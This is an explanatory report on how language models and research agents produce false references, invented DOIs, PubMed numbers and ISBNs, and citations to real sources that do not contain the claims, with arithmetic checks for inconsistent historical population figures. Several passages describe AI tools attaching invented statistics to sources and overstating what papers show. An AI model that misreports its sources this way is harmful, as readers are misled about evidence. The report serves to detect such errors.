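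The prompt probably raised the fabrication rates because it told the models to supply exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and not to return an empty list. A model that could recall only six relevant papers had to invent the rest or return too few. But asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference. Neither did switching on web search, though Xu and colleagues used an outside service that may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

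Naser tested ten models, mostly small or mid-range ones, on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557 references. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how closely it matched a real work, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year, and counted those below 80 as false. The share of false references ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5-mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini improved on the older GPT-4o-mini's 45 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5, which had a rate of 49 percent.

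In Naser's audit, 74 percent of references were false when the models were asked for recent work, and 55 percent were false when they were asked for "seminal" work. The overall rate was lower, at 42 percent, so it must include other kinds of request. It apparently includes a part of the experiment in which Naser gave the models lists of real papers and told them to choose five. If so, the models' rates for references written from memory would be higher than the published rates.

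Naser also ran a control test in which the prompt told the ten models not to cite papers, and none of them gave any references. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that these models followed the instruction.

Most of the false references in the audit resembled real works. For similarity, 58 percent of the false references scored between 65 and 79 and 31 percent scored between 50 and 64, while 6 percent had no detectable resemblance to anything published. Naser infers that models mainly distort real references, whereas Ansari concluded that they mainly make references up.

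The two samples help explain the disagreement. GPTZero was looking for citations it could not trace, so Ansari's set probably contains too few references with small errors. Naser's method relies on similarity scores, which can't be used to distinguish a distorted version of a real title from an invented title that shares words with a real one by chance, as often happens on popular topics.

Real references also recur more often than false ones. When Naser repeated a prompt three times, 89 percent of the references that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 29 percent of those that appeared only once. The supplied lists may have inflated that difference, but Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern without supplying lists. Repetition may therefore be a better sign that a reference is real than that a statistic is correct. Moayeri and colleagues found it of little use for statistics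 such as maternal mortality.

### Why the rates differ

Xu and colleagues and Naser both tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's rate of false references was 14 percent in the first study and 29 percent in the second, while Llama's was lower in the second, at 34 percent compared with 46. Differences between the tests must explain much of this disagreement, and one of the largest is what each study counts as false.

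The corrupted MuSR reference shows how much the definition matters. The table gives its score under three rules, counting both the conference and the year as wrong.

| Study | Rule | Result for the MuSR reference |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Title must closely match a real one | Valid |
| Naser | At least 80 points out of 100 | False, with about 70 to 75 points |
| *Predictable Confabulations* | Score from 0 to 1, with deductions for contradicted fields | Between 0 and 0.07 |

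A small change in the cut-off can also have a large effect on the measured fabrication rate. When Naser lowered the cut-off from 80 points to 65, the rate fell from 34 to 12 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 57 to 23 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a small check of references that scored between 65 and 79, nearly all referred to real works.

Studies also use different tasks. A request for 20 references on a topic tests whether a model can name real works. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch instead gave three models the title and first author of a real paper and asked for the full reference, with web search switched on. This mainly tests whether models corrupt the details of real references. The models got 84 percent of the fields right, but only 51 percent of the references were right in every field. Even with search, accuracy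 was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch found two patterns of error. In some references, the authors, title and journal were all wrong because the model had described a different work. In others, a single detail was wrong, such as a page number.

Ansari's percentages give the share of each type of false citation in a set that contained no correct ones, so they cannot show how often a model's references are false.

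### What this implies for local history

None of these studies tested historical demography, but a well-documented example comes from research on modern populations. A 2025 journal paper on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong cited up to 24 works that nobody could verify, attributed to real journals, according to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that the University of Hong Kong investigated and confirmed that AI had generated non-existent references in the paper.

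There may be only a handful of works on the population history of a single town, a much narrower subject than fertility in Hong Kong. For a topic with five works, the formula in *Predictable Confabulations* predicts a quality of about 0.27 for a model with 405 billion parameters. This suggests that a model writing from memory will often give false references for such a town. But the prediction is an extrapolation, because the narrowest topic in the study had 32 works. Newer models may also recall more than those in the study, which dates from May 2026.

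A false reference on local history would probably follow the patterns described above. It might credit a leading historian such as Wrigley with a study of a parish he never wrote about, or combine common surnames with the name of a real county journal. The title would probably repeat the place, subject and dates in the request. The specimen reference also has two short surnames and a title that exactly matches the passage's subject and dates. Many genuine local history articles share these features, so they are a reason to check a reference but don't prove it false.

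Genuine references may also be harder to confirm in this field. Much local history appears in books, pamphlets and the journals of small societies, which online catalogues cover less completely than computer science papers. A 1970s pamphlet on a town's parish registers may be missing from the catalogues these studies used, in which case their software would count a correct reference to it as false.

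## Why an invented DOI, PubMed number or ISBN can open an unrelated record

When a model gives an invented work an identifier, that identifier may open a different work. Readers can easily miss this, although they will notice an identifier that leads nowhere.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental health disorders and checked all 176 references. The model had invented 35 of the works and supplied DOIs for 33 of them. Of those DOIs, 21 (64 percent) opened unrelated journal articles and 12 did not work. With so few DOIs, the true share that open unrelated articles could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 78 percent, and the result covers only one model and one subject.

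Ansari describes a false citation at NeurIPS 2025 to a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL". The reference includes the number 2107.13586 from arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers. The number opens a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari warns that a reviewer who clicks the link may assume the reference is correct. Software can make the same mistake, so *CiteCheck* has an extra step for references whose identifier opens a paper with a dissimilar title.

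### How many of the possible codes are in use

The chance that an invented code opens a record depends on what share of the possible codes are in use. If a library numbers its 1,000 books from 1 to 1,000, every guess in that range leads to a book. If it labels them with random eight-letter strings instead, a guess will almost never lead to a book, because there are about 209 billion possible strings.

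| Identifier | How the codes are chosen | What an invented code usually opens |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed number | In sequence | Another article, if the number is in range |
| arXiv number | Year and month, then in sequence | Another paper, if the number is in range |
| DOI with a random suffix | At random | Nothing |
| DOI with a patterned suffix | From details such as year and volume | Nothing, or another article in the same journal |
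| Web address | Freely, by whoever runs the site | An error page, or the site's home page |

ISBNs work differently because their last digit is a built-in test for errors.

### PubMed and arXiv numbers

PubMed is a database of biomedical literature, including some population research, run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). NLM's *Elements descriptions* lists a population information programme at Johns Hopkins University among its past contributors. A PubMed number has one to eight digits. PubMed assigns the numbers in sequence, as the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)* explains. The sequence passed 41.6 million in 2026, so any eight-digit number that starts with 1, 2 or 3 is within the range already used.

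Recent PubMed numbers have few gaps. A dataset of PubMed records on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, contains 73 of the 83 numbers from 41610203 to 41610285, or 88 percent. PubMed may contain some of the other ten. Older parts of the sequence may have more gaps.

Neighbouring PubMed numbers often belong to unrelated articles. In the same dataset, 41610249 belongs to a study of how far human life span is inherited. Changing the last digit gives nine other numbers, and at least six of them belong to real records. For example, 41610240 is about controlling plastics with light, 41610246 is about radiation in deep space, and 41610248 is about biotechnology in China. Only 41610247 is about the inheritance of ageing. A model that gets one digit wrong will therefore often produce a working link to an article on another subject.

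An arXiv number gives the year and month in two digits each, followed by a full stop and a sequence number, which has had five digits since 2015. The number in Ansari's example, 2107.13586, belongs to the 13,586th paper of July 2021, so nearly any lower sequence number for that month should open a paper too. Five random digits would usually be too high to match a paper, because a month has far fewer than 99,999 papers. But a model that imitates real numbers will probably produce one low enough to match.

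Readers can quickly check an arXiv number because it includes the year and month the paper was posted. A number starting with 2107 is from July 2021, so it cannot belong to a paper posted in 2019.

### DOIs

Publishers choose the suffix of a DOI, and the DOI Foundation's *DOI Suffix* sets no limit on its length, so the number of possible DOIs is unlimited.

DataCite, another agency that registers DOIs, can automatically generate eight-character suffixes, such as 9te8-5h68. According to DataCite's *DOI Basics*, the system uses the digits and the alphabet without i, l and o, which people confuse with 1 and 0. These 33 characters allow 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, suffixes for each prefix. Even if an organisation had registered a million of them, a random guess would have about one chance in 1.4 million of opening a record.

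Many publishers use readable patterns in their DOIs instead. Crossref advises against this, partly because people and software then try to predict DOIs. Texas A&M University Libraries' *Conventions for Structuring DOIs* gives an older example, 10.21423/bovine-vol1977no12p30-34, which includes the journal, year, issue and pages. A model that has learned the pattern can build such a DOI from the rest of a reference.

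Some DOI patterns make it easy for an invented DOI to match a real article. The journal *Demographic Research* builds its DOIs from the year, volume and article number. *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai et al., 2025) lists the DOI 10.4054/DemRes.2008.19.6 in its references, which belongs to article 6 of volume 19, from 2008. Anyone who knows which volumes came out in which year can write a DOI ending in 1, 2 or 3 that will probably resolve.

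In other DOI patterns, only the start is readable. The false *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* reference that Naddaf and Quill examined has a DOI containing the journal's abbreviation and two six-digit numbers. The abbreviation is easy to copy, but the numbers allow up to a trillion combinations, which helps explain why this DOI doesn't open any record.

If GPT-4o had chosen suffixes at random, hardly any of the 33 DOIs in Linardon and colleagues' test would have worked. It probably reproduced DOIs it had learned from other articles, or followed publishers' patterns closely enough to match real ones. The counts alone are not enough to tell which.

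A wrong DOI can also appear on a reference to a real work. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the cited title resembled the title of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

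The dental article was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, a co-author, said the team had also used ChatGPT to help find references. Duane called this reference a corrupted citation that came from a language model's suggestion, and said the team had added it by accident while drafting. Cabanac reported the problem in January on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

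The Standard reports that several DOIs in the Hong Kong fertility paper did not give access to the cited articles. The publisher, Springer Nature, later retracted the paper, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*.

Three of the paper's DOIs have the prefix 10.1080, and two of them end in 1234, which looks odd. If the last four digits were random, the chance of that ending would be one in 10,000 for each DOI. A real DOI can end in 1234, so this is a reason to look up the articles rather than proof that they are false.

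### The ISBN check digit

In a thirteen-digit ISBN, the publisher calculates the last digit from the other twelve, so that software can detect typing errors. To test 978-0-306-40615-7, multiply the first twelve digits by 1 and 3 in turn:

| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
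| Result | 9 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 15 |

The results add up to 93, and the check digit must bring the total to a multiple of 10. This ISBN passes because its check digit is 7, which makes 100.

Only one of the ten possible final digits passes the check, so an ISBN with a random final digit has a 10 percent chance of passing. A failed check proves that the number contains an error, but not that a model invented it. Passing proves little about the reference, because a model may have copied another book's ISBN or used a calculator to work out the last digit. The check also doesn't show whether any publisher has used the number.

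The test is more useful on a list of books. If a model invents three ISBNs with random final digits, the chance that all three pass is 1 in 1,000.

The check catches any single wrong digit, but it misses some swaps. Exchanging the neighbouring 6 and 1 in the example gives 978-0-306-40165-7. The first twelve results now add up to 83, so the check digit is still 7 and the wrong number passes. This happens whenever the two swapped neighbours differ by 5.

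Older books, including many standard works of population history, have ten-digit ISBNs because thirteen-digit ISBNs only became standard in 2007. The two formats use different rules for the final digit, so testing the ten-digit version of the example, 0-306-40615-2, by the thirteen-digit rule would give a meaningless result. Books from before about 1970 originally had no ISBN, so an ISBN beside a Victorian parish history should belong to a later reprint.

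Mathias Schindler found invented ISBNs by accident while writing a tool to repair broken ones in Wikipedia. Schindler described the project in *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at 39C3, a technology conference held in Germany in December 2025. Schindler had expected mostly typing errors, but ISBNs with wrong check digits also led to passages that language models had written, and Schindler contacted the editors who had added them. The method misses invented ISBNs with a valid check digit, and Schindler cautions that models may stop getting the digit wrong.

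### Web addresses

An invented web address usually fails because site owners can name their pages however they like, and most possible names lead nowhere. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* describes how Wikipedia's volunteers treat a sudden rise in dead links as a possible sign of AI writing, especially if the Internet Archive, which stores copies of old web pages, has no copy either. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy does not prove that a page never existed.

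A working link to an organization's home page does not prove that the cited document exists. The Hong Kong paper cites a 2018 report on childcare places but links only to the home page of the government's Labour and Welfare Bureau.

### Innocent causes of a wrong identifier

People made mistakes in DOIs long before language models existed. An author can mistype a digit or copy the DOI from the line above in a reference list. Software can also corrupt a correct DOI. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* re-examined AI survey papers' references that had failed automated checks.

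*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classed 78.5 percent of the failures as real papers whose references the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs, and only 5.1 percent as pure inventions. In 29 cases, the DOI broke off after "10.48550/ar". The 78.5 percent figure may be too high, because the garbled references were on average only 36.8 percent similar to their closest matches, so some may have been false.

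Catalogues contain errors too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, listed one paper with the correct arXiv number but a title cut off in the middle. It also found a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist. An author who copies such an entry passes on the error even without using a language model.

Publishers also make mistakes, such as printing a DOI before registering it or failing to update its link when a journal moves to a new website. When a journal changes publisher, its older articles keep their DOIs, so another publisher's prefix does not prove an error. A year in the suffix that differs from the year of publication does not prove one either, because the publisher may have chosen the suffix earlier and cannot change it afterwards.

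PubMed numbers can stop working because NLM sometimes deletes records. Most deleted records are duplicates, according to ZB MED's *About Pubservatory*, so the article usually remains in PubMed under another number. The Claremont Colleges Library notes that PubMed never reuses a number, so a deletion can explain a dead link but not a link to an unrelated article.

A language model asked only to tidy a list of genuine references may also change some of the DOIs without the author noticing. In Linardon and colleagues' test, 45 percent of GPT-4o's references to real works contained errors, often in the DOI. If a DOI fails or opens the wrong article, the cited work may still exist, and a search for its title may find it.

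## Real sources that do not contain the claim

A reader who finds the cited work still has to check that it contains the claim. This check matters most when a chatbot has searched the web. Searching makes the chatbot less likely to invent a work, but it often cites a page that doesn't contain the claim.

### From search results to a cited figure

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the infant mortality rate in a small English market town around 1700. In this invented example, the software searches the web and finds three works:

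- an article on the town's parish registers, which counts baptisms and burials but gives no infant mortality rate
- a study of a nearby port, which gives a rate of 240 per 1,000 around 1700
- a study of the town behind a paywall, with a free abstract that gives an average rate of 180 for 1600 to 1800 and a table inside that gives 165 for 1700

The right answer is 165, but the software can't open the table. The model could reply that it found no rate for 1700. It may give one of these answers instead:

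| Rate given | Source cited | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Article on the registers | The rate belongs to the port |
| 190 | Article on the registers | The model filled the gap with a likely number from memory |
| 180 | Paywalled study | The rate is an average for two centuries |

Each answer cites a real work about the right town, so a reader who looked only at the titles would probably accept all three.

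Research agents, which companies often sell as "deep research", run many searches and write a long report, often with several models passing notes to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared this to a game of telephone. They ran three open-source agents on 20 research tasks and checked each component's output against the text it had received.

A component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent of the sampled outputs, compared with 1 to 15 percent for components that handled one page at a time. Mixing pages may not explain the whole gap, because the agents ran on different models and some of the single-page components only copied extracts.

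In the finished reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 59 percent of the claims that needed a citation. The figure was 29 percent for MS-Agent and 7 percent for TrajectoryKit. Most of the errors in the first two agents' reports were missing or incomplete citations, so the agent had often found the information somewhere. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them.

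Paywalls and scanned pages limit what search tools can open. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked five tools for articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. An earlier review had found 102 such articles, and the best tool found 42. When the researchers logged in to a university library, two of the tools found 82 and 79 articles, up from 42 and 15. Without a controlled login, the five tools together found only 2 of the 11 articles published before 2005 in the journal *Weather*, whose older articles are online only as scanned images. Many studies of parish registers are just as old, so search tools may miss them for the same reasons.

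AI tools can misread sources even when they have the full text. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the plume in depth. The tools wrongly included 40 to 79 percent of the articles that mention it only in passing. A tool could similarly cite a passing remark about a town's death rate as if it came from a study of the town. One tool, Google's NotebookLM, also attributed a quotation to an article when it came from a referee's comments on the manuscript, and gave a page number that the article does not have.

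### Wiki Education's review of 178 articles

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), it describes how it checked their work for AI-written text. It ran all 3,078 new articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. Pangram flagged 178, about 6 percent, and none from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

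Only 7 percent of the flagged articles, or about 12, had invented sources, which was fewer than the staff expected. But more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that an article cited a real and relevant-looking source for a statement, but the source did not contain the information.

A statement that fails verification may still be true, but the cited source gives no reason to believe it. Wiki Education does not say how many such statements it took for an article to fail, but it reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed.

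The review has no comparison group. Wiki Education does not report checking any of the other 2,900 articles, and human editors also cite sources that do not support their claims. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, describes software that looks for such citations. For the 10 percent of citations the software rated most doubtful, people preferred its suggested replacement to the original 70 percent of the time. That result confirms that Wikipedia already had weak citations, but it does not give the share of citations that failed to support their claims.

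For a fair comparison, reviewers would check flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses without knowing which were which. The difference would probably be large, because a human writer who had read the sources would rarely get nearly every citation wrong. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the two-thirds is due to AI.

The failure rate applies only to articles that Pangram flagged, not to all articles written with some help from AI. Pangram detects prose that resembles a model's output, so it is most likely to catch text pasted from a chatbot. A student who used a chatbot for ideas, read the sources and rewrote everything would probably not be flagged, and would probably have better citations too. False alarms are a smaller worry, since Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT. Wiki Education has since begun running participants' new edits through Pangram.

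Wiki Education also does not report whether the chatbots had searched the web. Some chatbots may have named well-known books from memory, and some students may have found the sources themselves and asked a chatbot to write the text. The review measures how often flagged articles had unsupported citations, but it cannot show that retrieval caused them.

### Swapped sources in translated articles

Models can separate claims from their sources even in translation, where the original article already has the sources beside the claims and the translator does not need to search for them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes the work of the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models.

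Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked some of these translations and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained whole paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page does not mention the family.

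A page number makes a citation look as if someone has checked the book, and few readers will have a copy to verify it.

Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list instead of picking out suspicious ones, so the errors are less likely to be rare exceptions. But a few articles are too few to give an error rate. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, accepted that errors occur but said its translators must check their text against the cited sources. He said some of the worst cases came from people who had produced an unusual amount of text for the hours they worked. The association is now adding a step in which a second model compares each translation with the original.

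### Web addresses that never existed

Search does not completely prevent invented sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often chatbots with search invent web addresses. They took answers to 100 research questions from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested every address in them. They counted an address as fabricated if it failed and the Internet Archive had no saved copy from any date.

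By this definition, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses were fabricated, depending on the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest. In total, 5 to 18 percent of the addresses did not work, including those of pages that had once existed.

The two research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7 percent, versus 4.8 percent for the eight simpler search systems. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent. The combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

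Some addresses counted as fabricated may once have worked, because the archive has gaps. But an invented address passes the test if the website redirects visitors to its home page instead of showing an error. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025.

In a second test with questions from 32 fields, the share of addresses that did not work ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Classical studies was also among the worst fields. The researchers suggest that specialised web pages are more likely to cause trouble, which would put local history at higher risk.

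None of these rates says whether a working page supports the claim. An answer could have no fabricated addresses and still misreport every source.

### What the citation scores count

Several tests do measure support, but their scores differ widely because they count different things.

*DeepResearch Bench* (DRBench, 2025) supplied the 100 questions that Rao and colleagues used. Its citation accuracy score is the share of statement-citation pairs in which a model judges that the cited page supports the statement. Rao and colleagues report that systems scored between 78 and 94 percent.

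The score leaves out statements that have no citation. A report with 10 supported citations and 90 invented claims with no source would score 100 percent. The benchmark therefore also counts the supported citations in each report. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, although its accuracy was lower than that of Perplexity Deep Research.

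The scores also depend on the questions. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) rewrote the 100 questions to be longer and more demanding. Citation accuracy was then 66 percent for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, 57 percent for Gemini and 5 percent for Perplexity. The team attributes the low scores to the harder questions, but a score as low as Perplexity's might also come from a fault in collecting or matching its citations.

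*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, reports "citation quality" scores of 42 to 65 percent. Each score is the share of available points that a system earned, not the share of its claims that the sources support. For each of 100 tasks, experts wrote a list of criteria, including about five on citations, such as whether the report cites the right primary documents. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. A report could lose points for citing a newspaper instead of an official document, even if the newspaper contained the claim.

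Perplexity's own system came first on *DRACO*, so the company had an interest in the result. The system stayed in first place when GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but its overall score fell from 70.5 to 50.4 percent.

A low citation score can also mean that a system hardly cites anything. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source agents citation scores of about 5 and 1 out of 100, mainly because they rarely attached a source to a particular claim. One of them still scored highest of the three tested agents on factual accuracy.

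*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search. Software checked separately whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
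| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Clicking the links would therefore catch few of the errors, because the reader would nearly always reach a page, usually on the right subject. To catch the rest, the reader would have to look for the specific fact on the page.

When models searched more, their citations supported the facts less often. Onweller and colleagues let two models use tools such as web search up to 2 times, then raised the limit in steps to 150. The share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources, which would fit the mistakes that Hirsch and colleagues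 found in summaries of several pages.

The test may have caused some of these failures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover. It also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, gives a much lower estimate, from an analysis that classed about 11 percent of 98,020 separate claims as insufficiently supported.

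Models judged the results in most of these tests, and they make mistakes too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges. The best had an F1 score of 0.75 at deciding whether a source supports a fact. F1 combines the share of supported claims a judge finds with how often it is right when it accepts a claim, and a perfect score is 1. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18 percent of the claims supported. Even so, a gap of a few points between two systems may come from the judge's mistakes.

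### Whether search has reduced the problem

Search has made invented works much rarer in good recent tools. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools in July and August 2026, with models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Every article the tools named in the five scored searches was real. By contrast, half of the references that Xu and colleagues collected from 13 earlier models were false. The two studies covered different subjects and models, so search may not account for the whole improvement.

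The recent tools still made mistakes. Two of the search reports gave wrong titles for real articles. In a sixth search, which the researchers did not score because the tool had used the answer list, the tool named an article that does not exist and gave it the DOI of an unrelated paper.

Unsupported citations have not declined in the same way, and in one widely used product they became more common. Oumi, an AI company, tested the AI Overviews above Google's search results on more than 4,000 factual questions. In early 2026, with Gemini 3, about 91 percent of the overviews were correct, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

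An overview failed Oumi's test if any of its claims lacked support. Oumi also checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page. These choices make the failure rate higher, but they do not explain the increase between versions, since Oumi tested both the same way.

More recent models also overstate their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions that nobody had answered. The models searched for earlier papers and described how far each one had gone towards an answer. They described 43 papers as answering nearly all of a question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The choice of questions partly explains the high error rate, since few papers could come close to answering a new one.

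Zyskind then had the models check each paper separately, with the full text if available. The models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a related test they kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so they were not rejecting everything. A model can therefore overstate a source in an answer and still detect the mistake when it has only that source to check.

None of these tests used historical population figures. A death rate is easier to check than a general description because the source either contains the number or does not. But many death rates are in tables, which Hirsch and colleagues left out of their test. The software may also have only the abstract, as in the market town example. A second check by the same model would then not find the missing rate either.

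## Using arithmetic to find contradictions in population figures

A reader can catch some false figures without opening a source, because population figures depend on one another. For example, life expectancy follows from death rates, and in most societies every husband has one wife. A language model that writes each figure to suit the words around it may produce numbers that look normal on their own but cannot all be true. The specimen passage about the invented market town contains three such contradictions.

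A contradiction proves that at least one figure is wrong or wrongly described, but not which one. People make these mistakes too.

### Life expectancy at birth and at age one

The specimen gives an infant mortality rate of 200 per 1,000, a life expectancy at birth of 35 and a further 36 years of life at age one. Any two of these figures determine the third almost exactly:

life expectancy at birth = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 + life expectancy at age one)

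Here q is the share of newborns who die in their first year, and a is the average time those infants lived, in years. The first part of the formula counts the time lived by the infants who died, and the second counts the first year plus the life expectancy at age one for each survivor. Canudas-Romo and Becker (2011), in *The crossover between life expectancies at birth and at age one*, use the same equation in a slightly different form.

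The specimen doesn't give a, but 0.3 of a year, or about 16 weeks, is a reasonable assumption. The result is:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 37 = 0.06 + 29.6 = 29.66

Life expectancy at birth should therefore be about 29.7 years, not 35. The assumption about a hardly matters, since any value from 0 to 1 gives between 29.6 and 29.8. Rounding can't explain the gap either, because an infant mortality rate of 195 and 36.5 years instead of 36 would still give only 30.2.

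Solving for the other figures shows how large the error must be. If the 35 and the infant mortality rate were both right, life expectancy at age one would have to be 42.7. If both life expectancies were right, the infant mortality rate would have to be about 54, well under half of England's rate in 1841.

In the past, life expectancy was normally higher at age one than at birth, because a child who reached one had survived the most dangerous year. If life expectancy at age one is 36, infant mortality has to fall to about 27 per 1,000 before the two are equal. Canudas-Romo and Becker found that life expectancy in Sweden in 1850 was 6.7 years higher at age one than at birth, and that the order did not reverse until 1965. The specimen's infant mortality rate implies a gap of 6.3 years, but its life expectancies are only one year apart.

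A similar test works at any age. Adding an age to the life expectancy at that age gives the average age at death of the people who reached it. This total can never fall as age rises, because moving to a higher age excludes only people who died before reaching it. For example, life expectancies of 45 at age ten and 33 at age twenty contradict each other, because the total falls from 55 to 53.

These tests assume that all the figures describe the same people in the same period. A historian might take infant deaths from every family in a register but adult deaths only from people who stayed in the parish. Sources also measure infant mortality in different ways. Canudas-Romo and Becker divide infant deaths by the total time infants lived in their first year, which is less than one year per birth. Their method would turn the specimen's 200 deaths per 1,000 births into a rate of 233 per 1,000 years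 lived. If the specimen's 200 were already such a rate, life expectancy at birth would be 30.6, which is still far from 35.

### Life expectancy and the crude death rate

In a population of constant size, the crude death rate follows from life expectancy at birth:

crude death rate = 1,000 ÷ life expectancy at birth

In a constant population, a life expectancy of 35 implies a crude death rate of 28.6 per 1,000. *Constant global population with demographic heterogeneity* (Cohen, 2008) explains that the size of such a population equals its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy. A town with 60 births a year and a life expectancy of 35 therefore has 2,100 inhabitants. It must also have 60 deaths a year to stay the same size, which is 28.6 deaths per 1,000 people.

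Cohen's version of the rule requires births to equal deaths, the risk of dying at each age to stay the same over time, and nobody to move in or out. Real populations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the reader needs to know how far the death rate can differ from the figure the rule gives.

Population growth affects the crude death rate by changing the population's age mix. *The Effects of Changes in Mortality and Fertility on Age Composition* shows that higher fertility gives a population a larger share of young people. Young adults seldom die, which lowers the crude death rate. But where infant mortality is high, more births also mean more infant deaths, which largely offset that reduction.

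Take the earlier example of 100 newborns with a life expectancy of 35, 40 of them dying at 2 and 60 at 57. Suppose that everyone dies at exactly those ages and that the population grows steadily by 0.5 percent a year:

- The people now dying at 57 belong to a smaller generation, so for every 100 births today there are 45.1 such deaths instead of 60.
- Deaths at age 2 fall only from 40 to 39.6, which makes 84.7 deaths in all.
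- Births exceed deaths by 15.3. This must equal 0.5 percent of the population, so the population is about 3,060.
- The crude death rate is 84.7 ÷ 3,060, or 27.7 per 1,000.

Growth has lowered the death rate by less than one point. Faster growth makes little further difference, and no steady rate of growth brings it below 27 in this example. Steady growth therefore can't explain a text that combines a life expectancy of 35 with a crude death rate of 15.

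The rule works badly for modern countries, where most deaths occur in old age and population growth therefore lowers the number of deaths much more. Dividing the United States population of about 337 million by a life expectancy of 77 gives 4.4 million deaths a year, but United Nations figures give about 3.3 million. In Sweden before about 1850, by contrast, the actual death rate fluctuated around the predicted one.

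Migration can cause larger differences in a single town. If many young adults arrive to work as servants, the death rate falls because they add more to the population than to the deaths. An epidemic raises the death rate, so the rate for one bad year need not match a life expectancy for half a century.

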